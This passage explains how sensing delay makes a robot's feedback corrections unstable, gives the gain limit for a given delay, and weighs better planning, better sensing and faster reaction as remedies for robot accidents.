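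With a delay of two steps, the robot makes the same correction three times before it sees the result of the first. The swings grow by an average of about 15% per step, and by step 19 the gripper is 14 cm off target. Nothing has disturbed the gripper since the original 1 cm bump, so the feedback caused all of the growth.

The robot can avoid this by making smaller corrections. If it removes only a fraction k of the measured error at each step, the error dies out as long as k is above zero and below

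2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

The limit is 1 for a delay of one step, 0.62 for two steps and 0.28 for five. Control engineers call k the gain.

A slow model can make a fast robot unstable. Suppose it takes 0.1 seconds to turn an image into a correction, and the robot removes half of the measured error at each step. At 10 actions a second, the delay is one step, and the error dies out. At 50 actions a second, the same delay is five steps, and the error grows because the robot makes five more corrections before it sees the effect of the first.

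Smaller corrections keep the gripper stable but take longer to bring it back. The robot can instead make one full correction and then ignore every image taken before that correction took effect. With a delay of two steps, the original error is gone at step 3 and doesn't return, but the robot responds late to any new bump that happens while it is ignoring images. If it has a good model of its own movements, it can also subtract the corrections already made from the error in the old image. It then responds to new bumps as soon as their images arrive, but any mistakes in the model carry over into the correction.

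The equation omits much of how a real robot works. Joint controllers usually run fast enough to keep the arm steady on their own, and many robots stand still while a language-model planner works. Standing still prevents the gripper from swinging back and forth, but the surroundings can still change in the meantime.

### Better plans, better sensing or faster reaction

One way to choose a remedy is to ask whether the accident would still have happened if the robot had seen everything or reacted instantly. A robot whose plan leaves a knife on the table would still leave it there with perfect vision and no delay. Removing that danger requires a better plan, which may come from a planner that recognises more hazards, from explicit safety conditions or from a person who reviews the plan before the robot moves.

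The Cruise taxi needed to interpret its sensor data better. Faster reactions would only have made it start to pull over sooner. It also needed a safer response to uncertainty, because no classifier is always right. For the peg that stops short of its hole, a force sensor is likely to help more than a larger vision model, because the camera may never show the contact.

The robot needs to react faster when its information is correct but old, as with the swinging gripper or a person who walks into the path of an arm. If the model can't run faster, the robot has to move more slowly, make smaller corrections or leave urgent decisions to a simpler controller.

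Preventing some dangers takes more than one of these remedies. The agent with the apple has to see the dirt on the plate, recognise that it matters and wipe the plate before putting the apple down. The remedies can also conflict. A larger model may recognise more hazards but take longer to process each image, so a designer who uses one to improve the plan may also have to slow the robot down.
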